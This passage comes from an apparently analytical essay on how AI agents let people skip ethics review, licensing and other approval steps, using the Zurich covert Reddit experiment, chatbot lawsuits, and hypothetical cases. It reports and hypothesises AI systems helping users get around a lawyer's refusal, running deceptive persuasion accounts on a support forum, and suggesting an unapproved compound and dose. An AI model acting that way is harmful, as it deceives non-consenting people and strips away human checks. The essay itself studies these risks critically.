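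The committee's advice was not legally binding, so the researchers could carry on despite its objections, and its review was not an approval step in the sense used here. The forum's moderators were closer to gatekeepers because they could ban the accounts, but the researchers did not ask them first. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who approached it beforehand.

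AI made the deception easier. Before language models, the team would have had to write every comment or hire people to do it, and a student assistant might have refused to pose as a rape victim. The researchers read each comment before posting it, so people remained responsible for what the software produced. They judged the comments harmless, but many of the forum's users disagreed. So did the bioethicist Samia Hurst, who says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants must know a study's risks even when they are low.

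The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish. These penalties worked because the researchers had an employer, a reputation and a paper they wanted to publish. Someone who ran the same experiment anonymously would have none of these to lose, and might never tell the moderators.

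This was therefore a failure of review inside a university, and it is weak evidence of how individuals outside one behave. But it does show that such an individual would need little to run a similar study, because the participants were already on the forum, the comments cost almost nothing, and nobody had to supply a drug or equipment.

### Medical, therapeutic and legal help without a licence

Licensing laws let people treat their own rashes and write their own court papers with a chatbot's help. The difficult legal question is whether the company that provides the chatbot is practising medicine, therapy or law without a licence.

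Several American states addressed part of this question in 2025. Nevada's AB 406 bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from using titles or wording that imply a healthcare licence. Both laws address misplaced trust, since a chatbot that calls itself a doctor relies on public confidence in medical licensing, much as He Jiankui's forged papers relied on confidence in ethics review. But a chatbot that makes no such claim can still give the same advice.

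Illinois went further with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public, and they may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. However, the Act exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so it is debatable whether it covers a general chatbot that its maker sells as an assistant but a user treats as a therapist.

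In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They mainly allege negligence and a defective product, but also that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. A human therapist who learned that a teenager was planning suicide would have a professional duty to act, and the case is partly about whether a company has a similar duty when its product holds similar conversations.

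In February 2025, a final order from the Federal Trade Commission required DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its product worked as well as a lawyer, but did not accuse it of lacking a licence.

Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. According to the complaint, a woman wanted to reopen a disability claim she had settled, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. She consulted ChatGPT, dismissed the lawyer and used the chatbot to help her file a series of motions, which Nippon says it had to pay lawyers to answer. OpenAI said the suit had no merit. If the complaint is accurate, the lawyer acted as an informal check by declining to pursue a hopeless case, and ChatGPT helped the client get around it.

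In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor deciding each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The patient skips the appointment, but a regulator has examined the system and can end the pilot.

These laws are easier to enforce than a rule against taking a chatbot's advice, because fining a few large companies is easier than policing millions of users. They are much weaker against a model that people can download and run on their own computers, because no company sees the conversation. They may also leave some people with no advice at all, since only some of those who ask a chatbot about a lump or an eviction notice would otherwise have asked a doctor or a lawyer.

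### More applications than reviewers can read

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists about their use of AI. Nearly half used it every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while roughly 25% said it had shrunk.

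Peter Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The scientists came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented.

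The survey did not count ethics applications. Many of the untested hypotheses concern molecules or materials and will never reach an ethics board. But a psychologist with twice as many ideas for experiments on people may well submit more protocols to a board that has the same number of members. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, raises the same worry about peer review and calls for new approaches to keep it working.

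Even a modest rise in applications can cause long delays at a committee that is already at capacity. Suppose a committee can review 100 applications a month and receives 100. If it starts receiving 120 a month, 240 will be waiting after a year, and a new applicant will wait more than two extra months. The members could prevent the queue by spending a sixth less time on each application, but this would be harmful if they saved the time by no longer checking whether two drugs interact, rather than by ignoring spelling mistakes.

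AI could also reduce boards' work, since an agent can fill in the missing information and fix the contradictions that cause many applications to be sent back. Boards can use AI too. The net effect on their workload depends on whether the number of applications grows faster than the time needed to review each one falls, and nobody appears to have measured either.

A long queue also gives people a reason to avoid review. A citizen scientist who would have waited three weeks for a voluntary opinion may not wait three months, so delays could lead to more research that no board reviews.

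### Bypass before AI

People were avoiding approval steps long before AI agents. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what about 689,000 users saw in their news feeds to test whether seeing more positive or negative posts affected what they posted. The effect was tiny. The users did not know about the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. According to Swissinfo's report on the Zurich study, academics, lawyers and politicians criticised Facebook when the results came out in 2014, and the company later admitted it had gone about the study the wrong way.

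Facebook could run that experiment because it controlled the feed. The Zurich team manipulated people on a platform it did not own, using only user accounts and a language model. Covert experiments on strangers used to be easiest for the companies that ran the websites, but AI has made them practical for almost anyone who can open an account.

Self-experimenters usually had professional skills. In 2020 Beata Halassy, a virologist at the University of Zagreb, treated her own recurrent breast cancer with viruses she had prepared in her laboratory. The tumour shrank and surgeons removed it. Several journals rejected her report because of ethical concerns before one published it in 2024. Halassy did not need an outside supplier because she had both the expertise and the laboratory. Conyngham had neither, and AI made up only for his lack of expertise.

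Do-it-yourself biology moved some of this work outside universities. Community laboratories opened in several cities, and hobbyists could order simple gene-editing kits by post. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, who sold such kits, stood in front of an audience and injected himself with DNA intended to make his muscles grow. It had no visible effect, and he later worried that such stunts would get somebody hurt. California responded in 2019 with a law that requires sellers of gene-therapy kits to warn buyers not to use them on themselves, but the law did not add an approval step.

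In one well-documented case, bypassing approval turned out well. From about 2015, people with diabetes used free software to connect glucose sensors to insulin pumps, so that the pump adjusted the dose automatically. They did not wait for a regulator to approve the combination. The users mainly risked their own health, many knew their condition extremely well, and they shared their experience openly. The evidence that persuaded doctors came from a randomised trial of 97 people, which had ethics approval. The trial, published in 2022, found that users of one such system spent about 14 percentage points more of their time with blood sugar in the target range than people who used a sensor and pump without it.

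These cases cannot show how dangerous bypassing approval usually is, because nobody keeps a register of home experiments and people who injure themselves may prefer not to explain how. The cases do suggest that bypasses were rare partly because few people had the necessary skill, a limit that AI is now removing.

### What still needs other people

When an AI agent lets someone skip an approval step, how much protection remains depends on what the activity needs besides knowledge and paperwork. For example, an agent can write a prescription, but a pharmacist can still refuse to fill it.

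| Activity | What an agent can do | What the person still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A personalised vaccine for a pet | Analyse the tumour data, suggest targets, draft the ethics application | Sequencing, a laboratory to make the vaccine, a vet |
| A house extension | Prepare drawings and calculations | Materials, building labour, often an electricity connection |
| An online survey | Write the questions, contact people, analyse the answers | An account, willing respondents, sometimes payment |
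| A covert persuasion experiment | Write the messages and measure the replies | Accounts, and strangers who do not know they are taking part |
| A lawsuit without a lawyer | Research the law and write the papers | A court that accepts them |

Materials and facilities are the hardest to replace. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive. This is consistent with the scientists' reports that their bottleneck has moved towards physical experiments. A dangerous drug trial therefore still involves several people who might refuse to help, whereas one person may be able to run a dangerous online persuasion experiment alone.

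People can refuse to take part in a study only if they know they are in one, so honest recruitment is a small check on bad research, which deception removes. The AI Village agents found it hard to recruit people openly, even for a harmless survey. The Zurich researchers avoided this difficulty by not asking people whether they wanted to take part.

Payment can act as a check if someone looks at what the money is for. The AI Village agents needed a person to upgrade their survey account, but a private user can give an agent a card number. Falling prices also reduce the number of people who have to agree. Conyngham paid UNSW about $3,000 for sequencing, and the centre's director at first had doubts about the request. Reason reports that an American company plans to offer whole-genome sequencing for $100 soon. A scientist taking on one unusual project will probably ask the dog's owner what it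 is for, but a company that sequences thousands of samples by post may never ask.

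## The argument that skipping approval loses safety, premise by premise

If suppliers stop asking what a project is for, people may be no worse off, because the questions may never have stopped anything, or something else may now protect people just as well. The argument that bypassing approval makes the world worse needs four premises:

1. Approval steps prevent some harm.
2. AI lets people act without them.
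3. Nothing else supplies the same protection.
4. The harm added exceeds the good gained.

Anyone who accepts the first three premises must conclude that skipping approval loses some safety, but could still welcome it if it cured enough people. "Some harm" could also mean very little harm, in which case even a small benefit from skipping approval would be worth having.

### Approval steps prevent some harm

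Critics of ethics boards can cite evidence that review changes nothing important. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Ethical Overkill* describes a 2010 survey of 45 institutions that had each reviewed the same protocol. Local scrutiny led to no substantial changes, and most of the edits just inserted standard wording. In *Let's abolish ethics committees* (2022), the psychologist Adrian Furnham proposes abolishing the committees and giving their work to expert lawyers and ethicists.

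The survey is good evidence that a forty-fifth review of the same protocol adds little. It is much weaker evidence about the first review, because the plan may have needed few changes only after somebody had already checked it. Furnham's proposal would replace one gatekeeper with another. In *Reforming University Ethics Boards*, Kaufmann wants to change the boards but still judges, without measuring it, that they make researchers think through risks, check that investigators are competent and protect privacy.

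There is better evidence outside research ethics that approval prevents harm. Fewer women died in childbirth where states licensed midwives, and Florida's building code greatly reduced storm damage. But the evidence is strongest for the activities that AI does least to help people do without approval, which weakens the argument. A midwife still has to attend the birth, and an inspector can still see a house extension. Online research on people is much easier to do unnoticed, and the evidence that review prevents injuries is weakest there.

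### AI lets people act without them

Stories about amateurs who achieve medical miracles with AI often leave out the experts. *AI手搓医学奇迹调查* (2026), an investigation published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu, examined three such stories. Paul Conyngham's vaccine for his dog relied on university scientists and an existing ethics approval. Douglas Yao, who has a Harvard doctorate in computational biology and more than ten papers in leading journals, announced a potential Alzheimer's drug designed in a garage laboratory with ChatGPT and automated equipment, for what Yao said was a thousandth of the usual cost. Yao had tested the drug only in mice. Conno Christou, a medical AI entrepreneur with lymphoma, used AI to interpret a scan that seemed to show the cancer returning, and so avoided unnecessary radiotherapy. Christou had used the software to cross-check the opinions of 12 leading doctors.

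Huxiu is right that none of the three was an ordinary person working alone. But an expert can bypass approval too, for example by working in a garage instead of a university laboratory, where safety and animal ethics committees oversee the work. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, add that an agent's performance depends less on its user's expertise if it needs no guidance. Untrained people could then attempt harmful projects that used to require skilled helpers. That is already realistic for much online work, but most amateurs who need a laboratory still have to ask somebody for help.

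### Nothing else supplies the same protection

A defender of skipping approval can reply that the threat of a lawsuit will keep people careful. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compares liability with safety rules that apply in advance and identifies four conditions that help decide which is better.

| Condition | Liability works better if | Rules in advance work better if |
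|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The person acting knows more | The authority knows more |
| Ability to pay | The person could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed the person's assets |
| Chance of a suit | Victims can tell who hurt them | The harm is hard to trace, delayed or thinly spread |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so few cases reach a court | Checking in advance is cheap compared with lawsuits |

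Shavell concluded that the law broadly follows this pattern, leaving most everyday accidents to the courts while regulating serious health and environmental hazards directly.

People usually know more about their own activities than an official does, which favours liability over prior approval. AI agents weaken that advantage, because someone can now carry out a project without understanding it. A homeowner who cannot read a structural drawing knows less about the project's dangers than the building department does. But when an amateur tries something new, a reviewer may know just as little about the dangers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated advance assessments cannot reliably predict harms that emerge only once people use an AI system.

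Ability to pay is a bigger problem for individuals. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how limited assets and unlikely lawsuits weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a person spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society makes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* as small as possible. But if the person has assets *y*, and the chance of a lawsuit after an accident is *q*, the person has a financial reason to minimise only

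*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets.

For example, suppose a $1,000 precaution would cut the risk of a $1 million accident from 2% to 1%. It saves society an average of $10,000, so it is worth buying. But if the person who would pay for it has only $20,000 and a one in four chance of being sued after an accident, it saves that person an average of only $50. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that courts could make up for unlikely lawsuits by raising damages, here to four times the harm. That would make no difference in this example, because the person cannot pay even the original $1 million.

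Victims are less likely to sue if they can't find out who hurt them. An agent can act through anonymous accounts, and some harms appear years later. Chan and colleagues suggest marking agents with identifiers and keeping logs of their activity, which could help investigators trace a user. The victim may still have trouble proving fault. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that negligence requires foreseeable harm, and that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. As agents' typical failures become better known, users will find it harder to say they could not have foreseen them.

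Administrative cost is the best argument for relying on liability. Every review costs money, while a court case costs money only after harm. Suppose amateurs run 10,000 anonymous surveys a year and reviewing each would cost $500, or $5 million in total. If one survey a year did $100,000 of harm and led to another $100,000 in legal costs, relying on the courts would cost only $200,000, including the harm. Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people, though. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

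### Insurance and other people who could pay

Insurance could partly solve the problem of people who cannot pay. An insurer that can see what precautions its customers take can charge careful ones less. If it cannot see them, a fully insured person has less reason to be careful. *Acting with AI* (2026) makes the related point that insurance settles who pays but not who is responsible or why.

People with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance against damages they could never pay, so a government would probably have to make it compulsory. Somebody would then need to check that an amateur biologist was insured before selling them equipment or allowing the work, which would be an approval step where the insurer decides who can go ahead.

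Victims could instead sue the company that made or runs the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests that those who design, deploy and supervise agents could be liable for foreseeable harm. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that join a private oversight scheme from liability for harm caused by users' misuse, so a victim might have only the user left to sue. Even when the law allows a claim against a company, the company may be unable to pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) says that many AI legal services come from young companies with limited funds, which often restrict their liability by contract. Their customers would also need legal expertise to sue, and may have turned to AI because they could not afford any.

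In Shavell's model, using both liability and approval is often better than using either alone. The standard set in advance can then be lower, because the threat of a suit makes people who create larger risks do more than the standard requires. But if people have too little money or too little chance of being sued, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the standard. Many individuals with AI agents are probably in that position when their projects could seriously hurt other people. The premise that nothing else protects as well is therefore plausible for those projects but false for many cheap, low-risk ones.

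### The harm added exceeds the good gained

Adults may climb Everest, smoke, or refuse an operation that would save their lives, so it is hard to justify stopping a dying person from trying an unproven drug. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others, not merely for their own good. On this view, the choice belongs to the patient, so it hardly matters whether a gatekeeper would choose better.

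Skipping approval could also bring treatments sooner, as it did for people with diabetes who built their own insulin systems. It could also free people from gatekeepers who protect established businesses. Doctors who competed with midwives campaigned for midwives to be licensed, and lawyers have a financial interest in limiting who may give legal advice. A rule that forbids cheaper legal help does not benefit families who cannot afford a lawyer.

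Some benefits of medical AI don't count in favour of bypass, however, because people can have them and keep the approval steps. OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Lauren Bannon, whose diagnosis did not fit, gave the chatbot months of symptoms and blood results. It suggested a thyroid disease and prompted an antibody test, which led to scans and a biopsy that revealed cancer. This is a company's story about its own product, but even at face value it doesn't show that skipping approval helped, because Bannon went on to have surgery and radioactive iodine treatment. Nor does the study described in ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026), in which a research team's model helped explain long-standing illnesses.

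Consent has limits even when a person risks only their own health. Mill gives the example of someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because the person crossing does not want to fall into the river. Someone who takes a drug without knowing that it reacts badly with their heart medicine is in much the same position. This is a good argument for making sure people hear about a danger, but a weak one for vetoing their choice once they understand it.

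Harm to other people is different because nobody can consent on a stranger's behalf. Bystanders also have less protection. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the pain and injury of an accident always give people some reason to look after themselves. A person who puts only others at risk has no such reason to be careful, and the threat of a lawsuit may be a poor replacement, as Shavell's formula shows.

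Irreversible harm is often a reason for caution, but waiting can cause it too. A dying patient who waits too long for a drug cannot get the time back. By contrast, someone who wants to release a new organism can usually wait, and the organism may be impossible to recall once released.

Skipping trials also deprives future patients of reliable evidence. Suppose 200 people try a useless supplement at home and 60 recover, as they would have without it. Forty of those 60 post about it online, but only ten of the other 140 do. Of the 50 reports a reader finds, 80% describe a recovery. A trial that gave the supplement to a random half of the same people would probably show similar recovery rates in both groups. The home users may have consented to every risk they took, but later buyers will rely on misleading evidence.

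Approval can also protect the person who wants to act. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes and that fear of unpredictable lawsuits discourages useful activity. If meeting a standard set in advance reduces or removes liability, more people will be willing to act. A researcher who skips review to save a month may give up some of that protection.

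Nobody has added up these harms and benefits for skipping approval in general, and an overall figure would combine activities that have very little in common. It is easier to judge whether the premise holds for particular people.

### A man who treats only himself

Suppose a retired bus driver with severe migraines asks an agent to find him a treatment. The agent suggests a compound sold online for laboratory research and calculates a dose. He takes it at home and tells nobody.

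He has lost the judgement of a doctor who isn't in pain and who might have refused the compound or chosen a safer dose. What he took isn't in his medical records, which could slow down an ambulance crew. If the compound damages his liver, the authorities may never connect his case with others. He still has some protection, because he wants to stay alive, the agent may warn him about interactions, and he can ask his doctor for a blood test. Liability offers little protection, since he would be the victim of a risk he chose himself.

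The loss could matter a great deal to him. The gamble may be reasonable if he has already tried the standard drugs and they failed, but he is probably taking an unnecessary risk if he has never seen a doctor. Still, the choice is mostly his, and Mill's bridge example suggests warning him clearly and then letting him decide.

His case is simple only if nobody else is affected. If he drives his granddaughter home while drowsy, he puts her and other road users at risk. Someone who treats an infectious disease badly may pass it on. If he posts his recipe and a thousand people follow it, his treatment affects them too.

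### A woman who experiments on strangers online

Suppose a marketing graduate wants to know whether shame or encouragement better helps people stop drinking. Her agent opens forty accounts on a support forum and poses as former drinkers. It sends shaming messages to 1,000 members and encouraging ones to another 1,000, and records who reports a relapse.

An ethics board would almost certainly have questioned the deception. It might have required consent, excluded people in crisis, or made her stop if one group did badly. It would also have given the members someone to complain to. In much of the United States, the law would not have required her to consult a board, with or without AI. AI only removed the need for helpers who might have objected.

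The forum's moderators can still ban her accounts, and the AI company may keep a record of the messages or refuse to write some of them. These protections may come too late. The moderators act only once they notice something, and by then a member may have started drinking again.

The courts are unlikely to make up for the skipped review. A member who doesn't know about the experiment can't sue over it, and one who does would struggle to prove that one cruel message caused a relapse. If the shaming messages did $300 of harm to each of 1,000 people, the total would be $300,000, but nobody would pay a lawyer $5,000 to recover $300. A class action could combine the claims, but somebody would first have to discover the experiment.

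The loss matters here even if most members are unharmed and the results are useful. She gets the answer she wanted, while people who came to the forum for help bear the risk. They had no chance to refuse, so respect for people's own choices counts against her. If she had instead asked volunteers to fill in an honest, anonymous questionnaire about drinking, skipping board review would probably have lost very little.

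### A man whose bacterium could harm a whole town

Suppose a hobby biologist wants to clear the algae from the lake that supplies drinking water to his town of 20,000. An agent helps him modify a bacterium to do this. The bacterium works in his aquarium, so he plans to release it into the lake.

Nearly everything an approval step does would be useful here. A regulator could refuse, or insist on trials in a closed pond. An ecologist with no attachment to the project might think of dangers that an aquarium cannot reveal. A wait of several months could show whether the bacterium changes over time. The residents would have a say, and the water company would know what to test for. If he tells nobody, they lose all these protections. A supplier or a neighbour might still ask questions, and the AI developer's safeguards might block part of the work. Criminal law also applies, but the threat of prison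 does little to deter a man who believes he is helping.

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the release does $200 million of damage. The average cost is $200,000, or $10 per resident. If he owns $50,000 and would certainly lose it all in a lawsuit after a disaster, his average loss is only $50. After a disaster, his savings would provide $2.50 for each person in the town.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses ways to pay for catastrophes that would bankrupt whoever caused them. One is strict liability, which requires payment regardless of fault and already applies to nuclear power. Another is a scheme that spreads the remaining cost across the AI industry. If that scheme covered what users do with AI, it could pay for bottled water and medical care, but it could not remove the bacterium from the lake.

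A clean lake might be worth $10 to each resident, and a regulator that had checked his figures might approve the release. But he has no good way to check them himself, and if he is wrong, almost all the harm will fall on other people. His right to risk his own body doesn't extend to the town's water. He also can't ask 20,000 people one by one for their consent, so some public body has to decide for them. If hobbyists beside a hundred other lakes have the same idea, it becomes more likely that one of them will go ahead by mistake, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

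## Reforming ethics review so that people still use it

The marketing graduate who wants to know how best to help people stop drinking has little reason to consult an ethics board. The law usually doesn't require it, the review might take a month, and the board might say no. But if she could get a useful opinion on an honest version of her study within two days, she might ask for one.

People who can avoid review will tend to seek it only if they think it is worth the time and money. AI agents make this choice more common, because fewer researchers need a university and so come under its ethics board. Making review cheaper could therefore protect more people, even if each review became slightly less thorough. This example uses invented numbers for projects that nobody is obliged to submit:

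| Type of review | Projects reviewed | Harm prevented in each reviewed project | Total harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and thorough | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Fast and less thorough | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Fast and equally thorough | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The table assumes that all projects are equally dangerous. If the extra applicants are mostly people with harmless questionnaires, the gain will be much smaller. Less thorough review would also reduce protection for participants in university studies, because university researchers can't easily avoid review. The best reforms therefore remove only the parts of the process that don't protect anyone.

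Nobody appears to have measured how many more people seek review when it becomes easier to get, so the size of this effect is conjecture. Some indirect evidence suggests that people will use a convenient service. The Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, a publicly funded research institution in Austria, lets outside social scientists apply to its ethics committee if they have no other. Grohmann, who heads the committee, writes that the service quickly became popular, although Austrian law does not require these researchers to have a review. But they often need approval to publish or to join international projects, and a private individual may not need it. People also avoid boards for reasons other than inconvenience. In the survey of schizophrenia researchers described earlier, ethical doubts and practical difficulties deterred people from submitting a study more than wariness of the board did.

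### Lighter review for low-risk studies

Exempting harmless studies saves the most work for the least risk, if someone can reliably identify them. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* describes how American boards handled a rush of applications early in the pandemic. The boards sent the vast majority through the exempt or expedited routes, which probably left them more time for the riskier studies. They also held extra meetings and reviewed COVID-19 studies first, so the lighter routes only partly explain how they coped.

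Brazil exempts opinion surveys from ethics review if nobody could identify the participants. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), a cybersecurity paper, cites this rule to explain why its researchers did not seek approval. Researchers can follow a rule this simple with almost no effort. However, the exemption depends on anonymity, and an anonymous survey can still distress people, for example by asking about abuse.

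Britain is testing simpler ethics review for studies that still need approval. In one Health Research Authority pilot, researchers answer fewer application questions if their participants are health and care staff rather than patients. Another pilot lets one ethics approval cover a programme of related studies. It excludes drug trials and certain other higher-risk studies. Programme approval saves repeated paperwork, but a committee may miss a danger that appears only in the details of a later study.

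The main risk of any exemption is that people will misclassify their own studies. US federal guidance advises that someone other than the investigator should decide, but a person working alone has nobody to ask. A public questionnaire could help. In its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), the Health Research Authority promises to update and test an online tool for working out whether a project is research. A similar tool for risk could ask whether participants know they are in a study, whether anyone could identify them, and whether a bad result could hurt them. The graduate's covert experiment would fail the first question if she answered honestly.

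### Single IRBs and the work that remains

Requiring a single IRB for a multi-site study removes duplicate decisions, but it may not make the study start sooner. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one quality improvement study through 14 American boards before the requirement existed, and 13 of the boards reviewed it independently. Twelve boards used the expedited route, two held a full meeting, and 11 sites required documented consent. Local researchers took an average of 45 days to submit the study and the boards took an average of 14 days to approve it, so about three-quarters of the time passed before a board had anything to review. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and conflicting interpretations of the rules may have caused the delay.

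Under a single IRB, each site still has to agree in writing to rely on the outside board, tell that board about local laws and conditions, and check its own staff's training and conflicts of interest. A hospital's pharmacy and radiation committees may review the study separately.

Research since the requirement took effect suggests that these arrangements have cancelled out much of the expected saving. Pearce cites an investigation that concluded that single review had often "shifted or even increased burden rather than reduced it". Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023) reported duplicate local reviews, inconsistent procedures and delays in starting studies, and Lidz and colleagues found that agreements between institutions created new bottlenecks. Pearce chose these studies to argue against the boards, but their findings are consistent with how much work each site still has to do.

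Using a single IRB also removes the chance that a second board will notice what the first one missed, though that loss may be small. When 43 veterans' clinics reviewed the same study, one rejected it as too risky, but its refusal could protect only its own patients. A local board's discovery protects patients elsewhere only if the board warns the other sites and they listen. The single board could get most of this benefit by inviting each site to report dangers without giving each one a vote.

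The single-IRB requirement does not yet cover all American trials. The Common Rule requires US institutions in a multi-site study to "rely upon approval by a single IRB", with some exceptions (eCFR, *Cooperative Research*). In September 2022, the FDA proposed a similar requirement for the research it regulates (*Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research*, 2022), and the comment period closed that November (WCG, *Demystifying FDA Processes*). But in February 2026 the FDA's rule still only allowed institutions to "use joint review" or a similar arrangement (Code of Federal Regulations, *Cooperative research*). Many company trials already use one independent board voluntarily, so the proposal may change less than its scope suggests, and it would not help an individual running a study alone.

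### The Real-Time IRB

The Medical College of Wisconsin shortened its ethics reviews by bringing researchers into the board's meetings. Normally, if an application lists 30 participants and the consent form lists 40, the board asks for a correction, the researchers send it back, and staff check it. Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%* reports that such an error used to take a week or two to resolve. Under the "Real-Time IRB", the lead investigator and a colleague attend the meeting, answer questions and correct the documents at a computer across the room. The board then approves the study on the spot. If a company sponsors the study, its staff stay available by phone to agree to changes.

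Pearce quotes a fall in turnaround time from 63 days to 18.8, and Relias Media reports a fall from 70.6 days to 20. Published estimates of the overall reduction range from 40%, which would still be a large improvement, to about 70%.

Some of the difference probably comes from which researchers took part. When the scheme began, the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-time IRB Experiment* let investigators nominate themselves only if a board had approved at least three of their recent protocols at the first meeting. These investigators would probably have had faster reviews than average anyway. The college also requires departmental and other supporting reviews to be complete before the board schedules a study, so time spent on them may not count towards the target.

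The method is still convincing because it removes a specific cause of delay. It also let the board quickly find a practical mistake in one trial, where the researchers planned to hide which treatment patients received by covering the intravenous bags. A pharmacist on the board knew that the drug came in a bottle, and the team agreed on a solution during the meeting. The board could have raised the same problem by letter, but settling it would have taken longer.

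A real-time review adds three to ten minutes to a meeting and needs an extra staff member, so the board does only one per meeting. The researchers have to give up part of a day. Members may find it harder to refuse a colleague in front of them, although nobody appears to have tested whether this leads to more false approvals. Ryan Spellecy, who directed the college's programme for protecting research participants, told Relias Media that real-time review was not a complete solution.

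Northcentral University, an online institution in California, cut its average ethics review time for student studies from 65 days to eight, according to unpublished data in Young (2021), *IRB Reduces Student Study Review Time from 65 Days to 8 Days*. Saving this time could matter more for students than for professors, because a student with a few months to finish a thesis can easily drop a delayed study. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* describes an earlier survey of 43 sites and more than 1,400 protocols, in which boards with experienced staff and more applications approved studies faster. Small boards might therefore save time by merging or sharing staff.

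Under a process called Combined Review, Britain reviews the ethics of a drug trial at the same time as its medicines regulator assesses the drug. Pathology in Practice's *UK clinical trials approved faster thanks to AI and reforms* describes this as a way to avoid duplication. Approval times fell from 91 days to 41, according to Computer Weekly, but the government credited AI and simpler procedures together, so the figure doesn't show what either achieved alone. The Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) reports that ethics committees reviewed 3.1% more applications that year and still finished 99.8% of drug trial reviews within the 60-day target.

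### Audits after approval and accreditation

A board could ask fewer questions in advance and check some studies after they begin. Suppose it receives 1,000 low-risk applications a year and spends five hours on each, or 5,000 hours. If it spent one hour on each application and ten hours auditing each of 100 randomly chosen studies, the total would be 2,000 hours. Auditors can also find problems that don't appear in an application, such as a researcher who never gave participants the approved consent form.

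Participants may already have been hurt by the time a study is audited. Audits are therefore better suited to studies whose likely mistakes are small and reversible, such as keeping names for longer than promised. They also work mainly on people with something to lose. A university can suspend a researcher who breaks the rules, but an auditor may not be able to find someone who ran a survey from an anonymous account.

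Accreditation is less likely to make anyone seek review, because it adds work for the board without shortening the application. Most of the evidence that it improves protection is the opinion of people at accredited organisations. It may be more useful to outsiders choosing among unfamiliar boards, since federal registration proves very little about a board, as GAO showed by registering a fictitious one.

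### How AI-assisted review would work

AI could make review less burdensome without removing any of the board's questions. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose "Chat-IRB", a language model adapted to one board's work. The board would first collect its past applications, decision letters and minutes, along with the relevant laws and policies. Engineers would train an existing model further on this material and let it look up the documents while answering. The board would test the system against its own past decisions before using it on new applications. The board could run the model on its own computers to keep applications confidential.

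The system would then help at four stages. The right-hand column applies them to the sleeping-pill trial in people over seventy described earlier.

| Stage | What the software would do | In the sleeping-pill trial |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Look for missing information and suggest an exempt, expedited or full review | Find that the consent form leaves out the risk of falls, and suggest a full review |
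| Preliminary report | Summarise the plan, find similar cases and draft an assessment of risks and benefits | List the safeguards the board required in earlier trials with older people |
| Consistency check | Compare the board's proposed decision with past ones, and the study's documents with one another | Show that the board required monthly accident reports last time but not this time |
| Help during the meeting | Search for evidence and precedents when members ask | Find reports of the pill interacting with common heart medicines |

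The board would still make the decision. Applicants could also use the screening tool before they submit, which might avoid weeks of correspondence about missing documents.

The literature search could be the most valuable part. A separate search could have found the old reports of lung damage that the researcher in Ellen Roche's study missed. An AI system can run one for every drug study at little cost, but it would need access to old journals, and somebody would have to check that the papers it cited existed.

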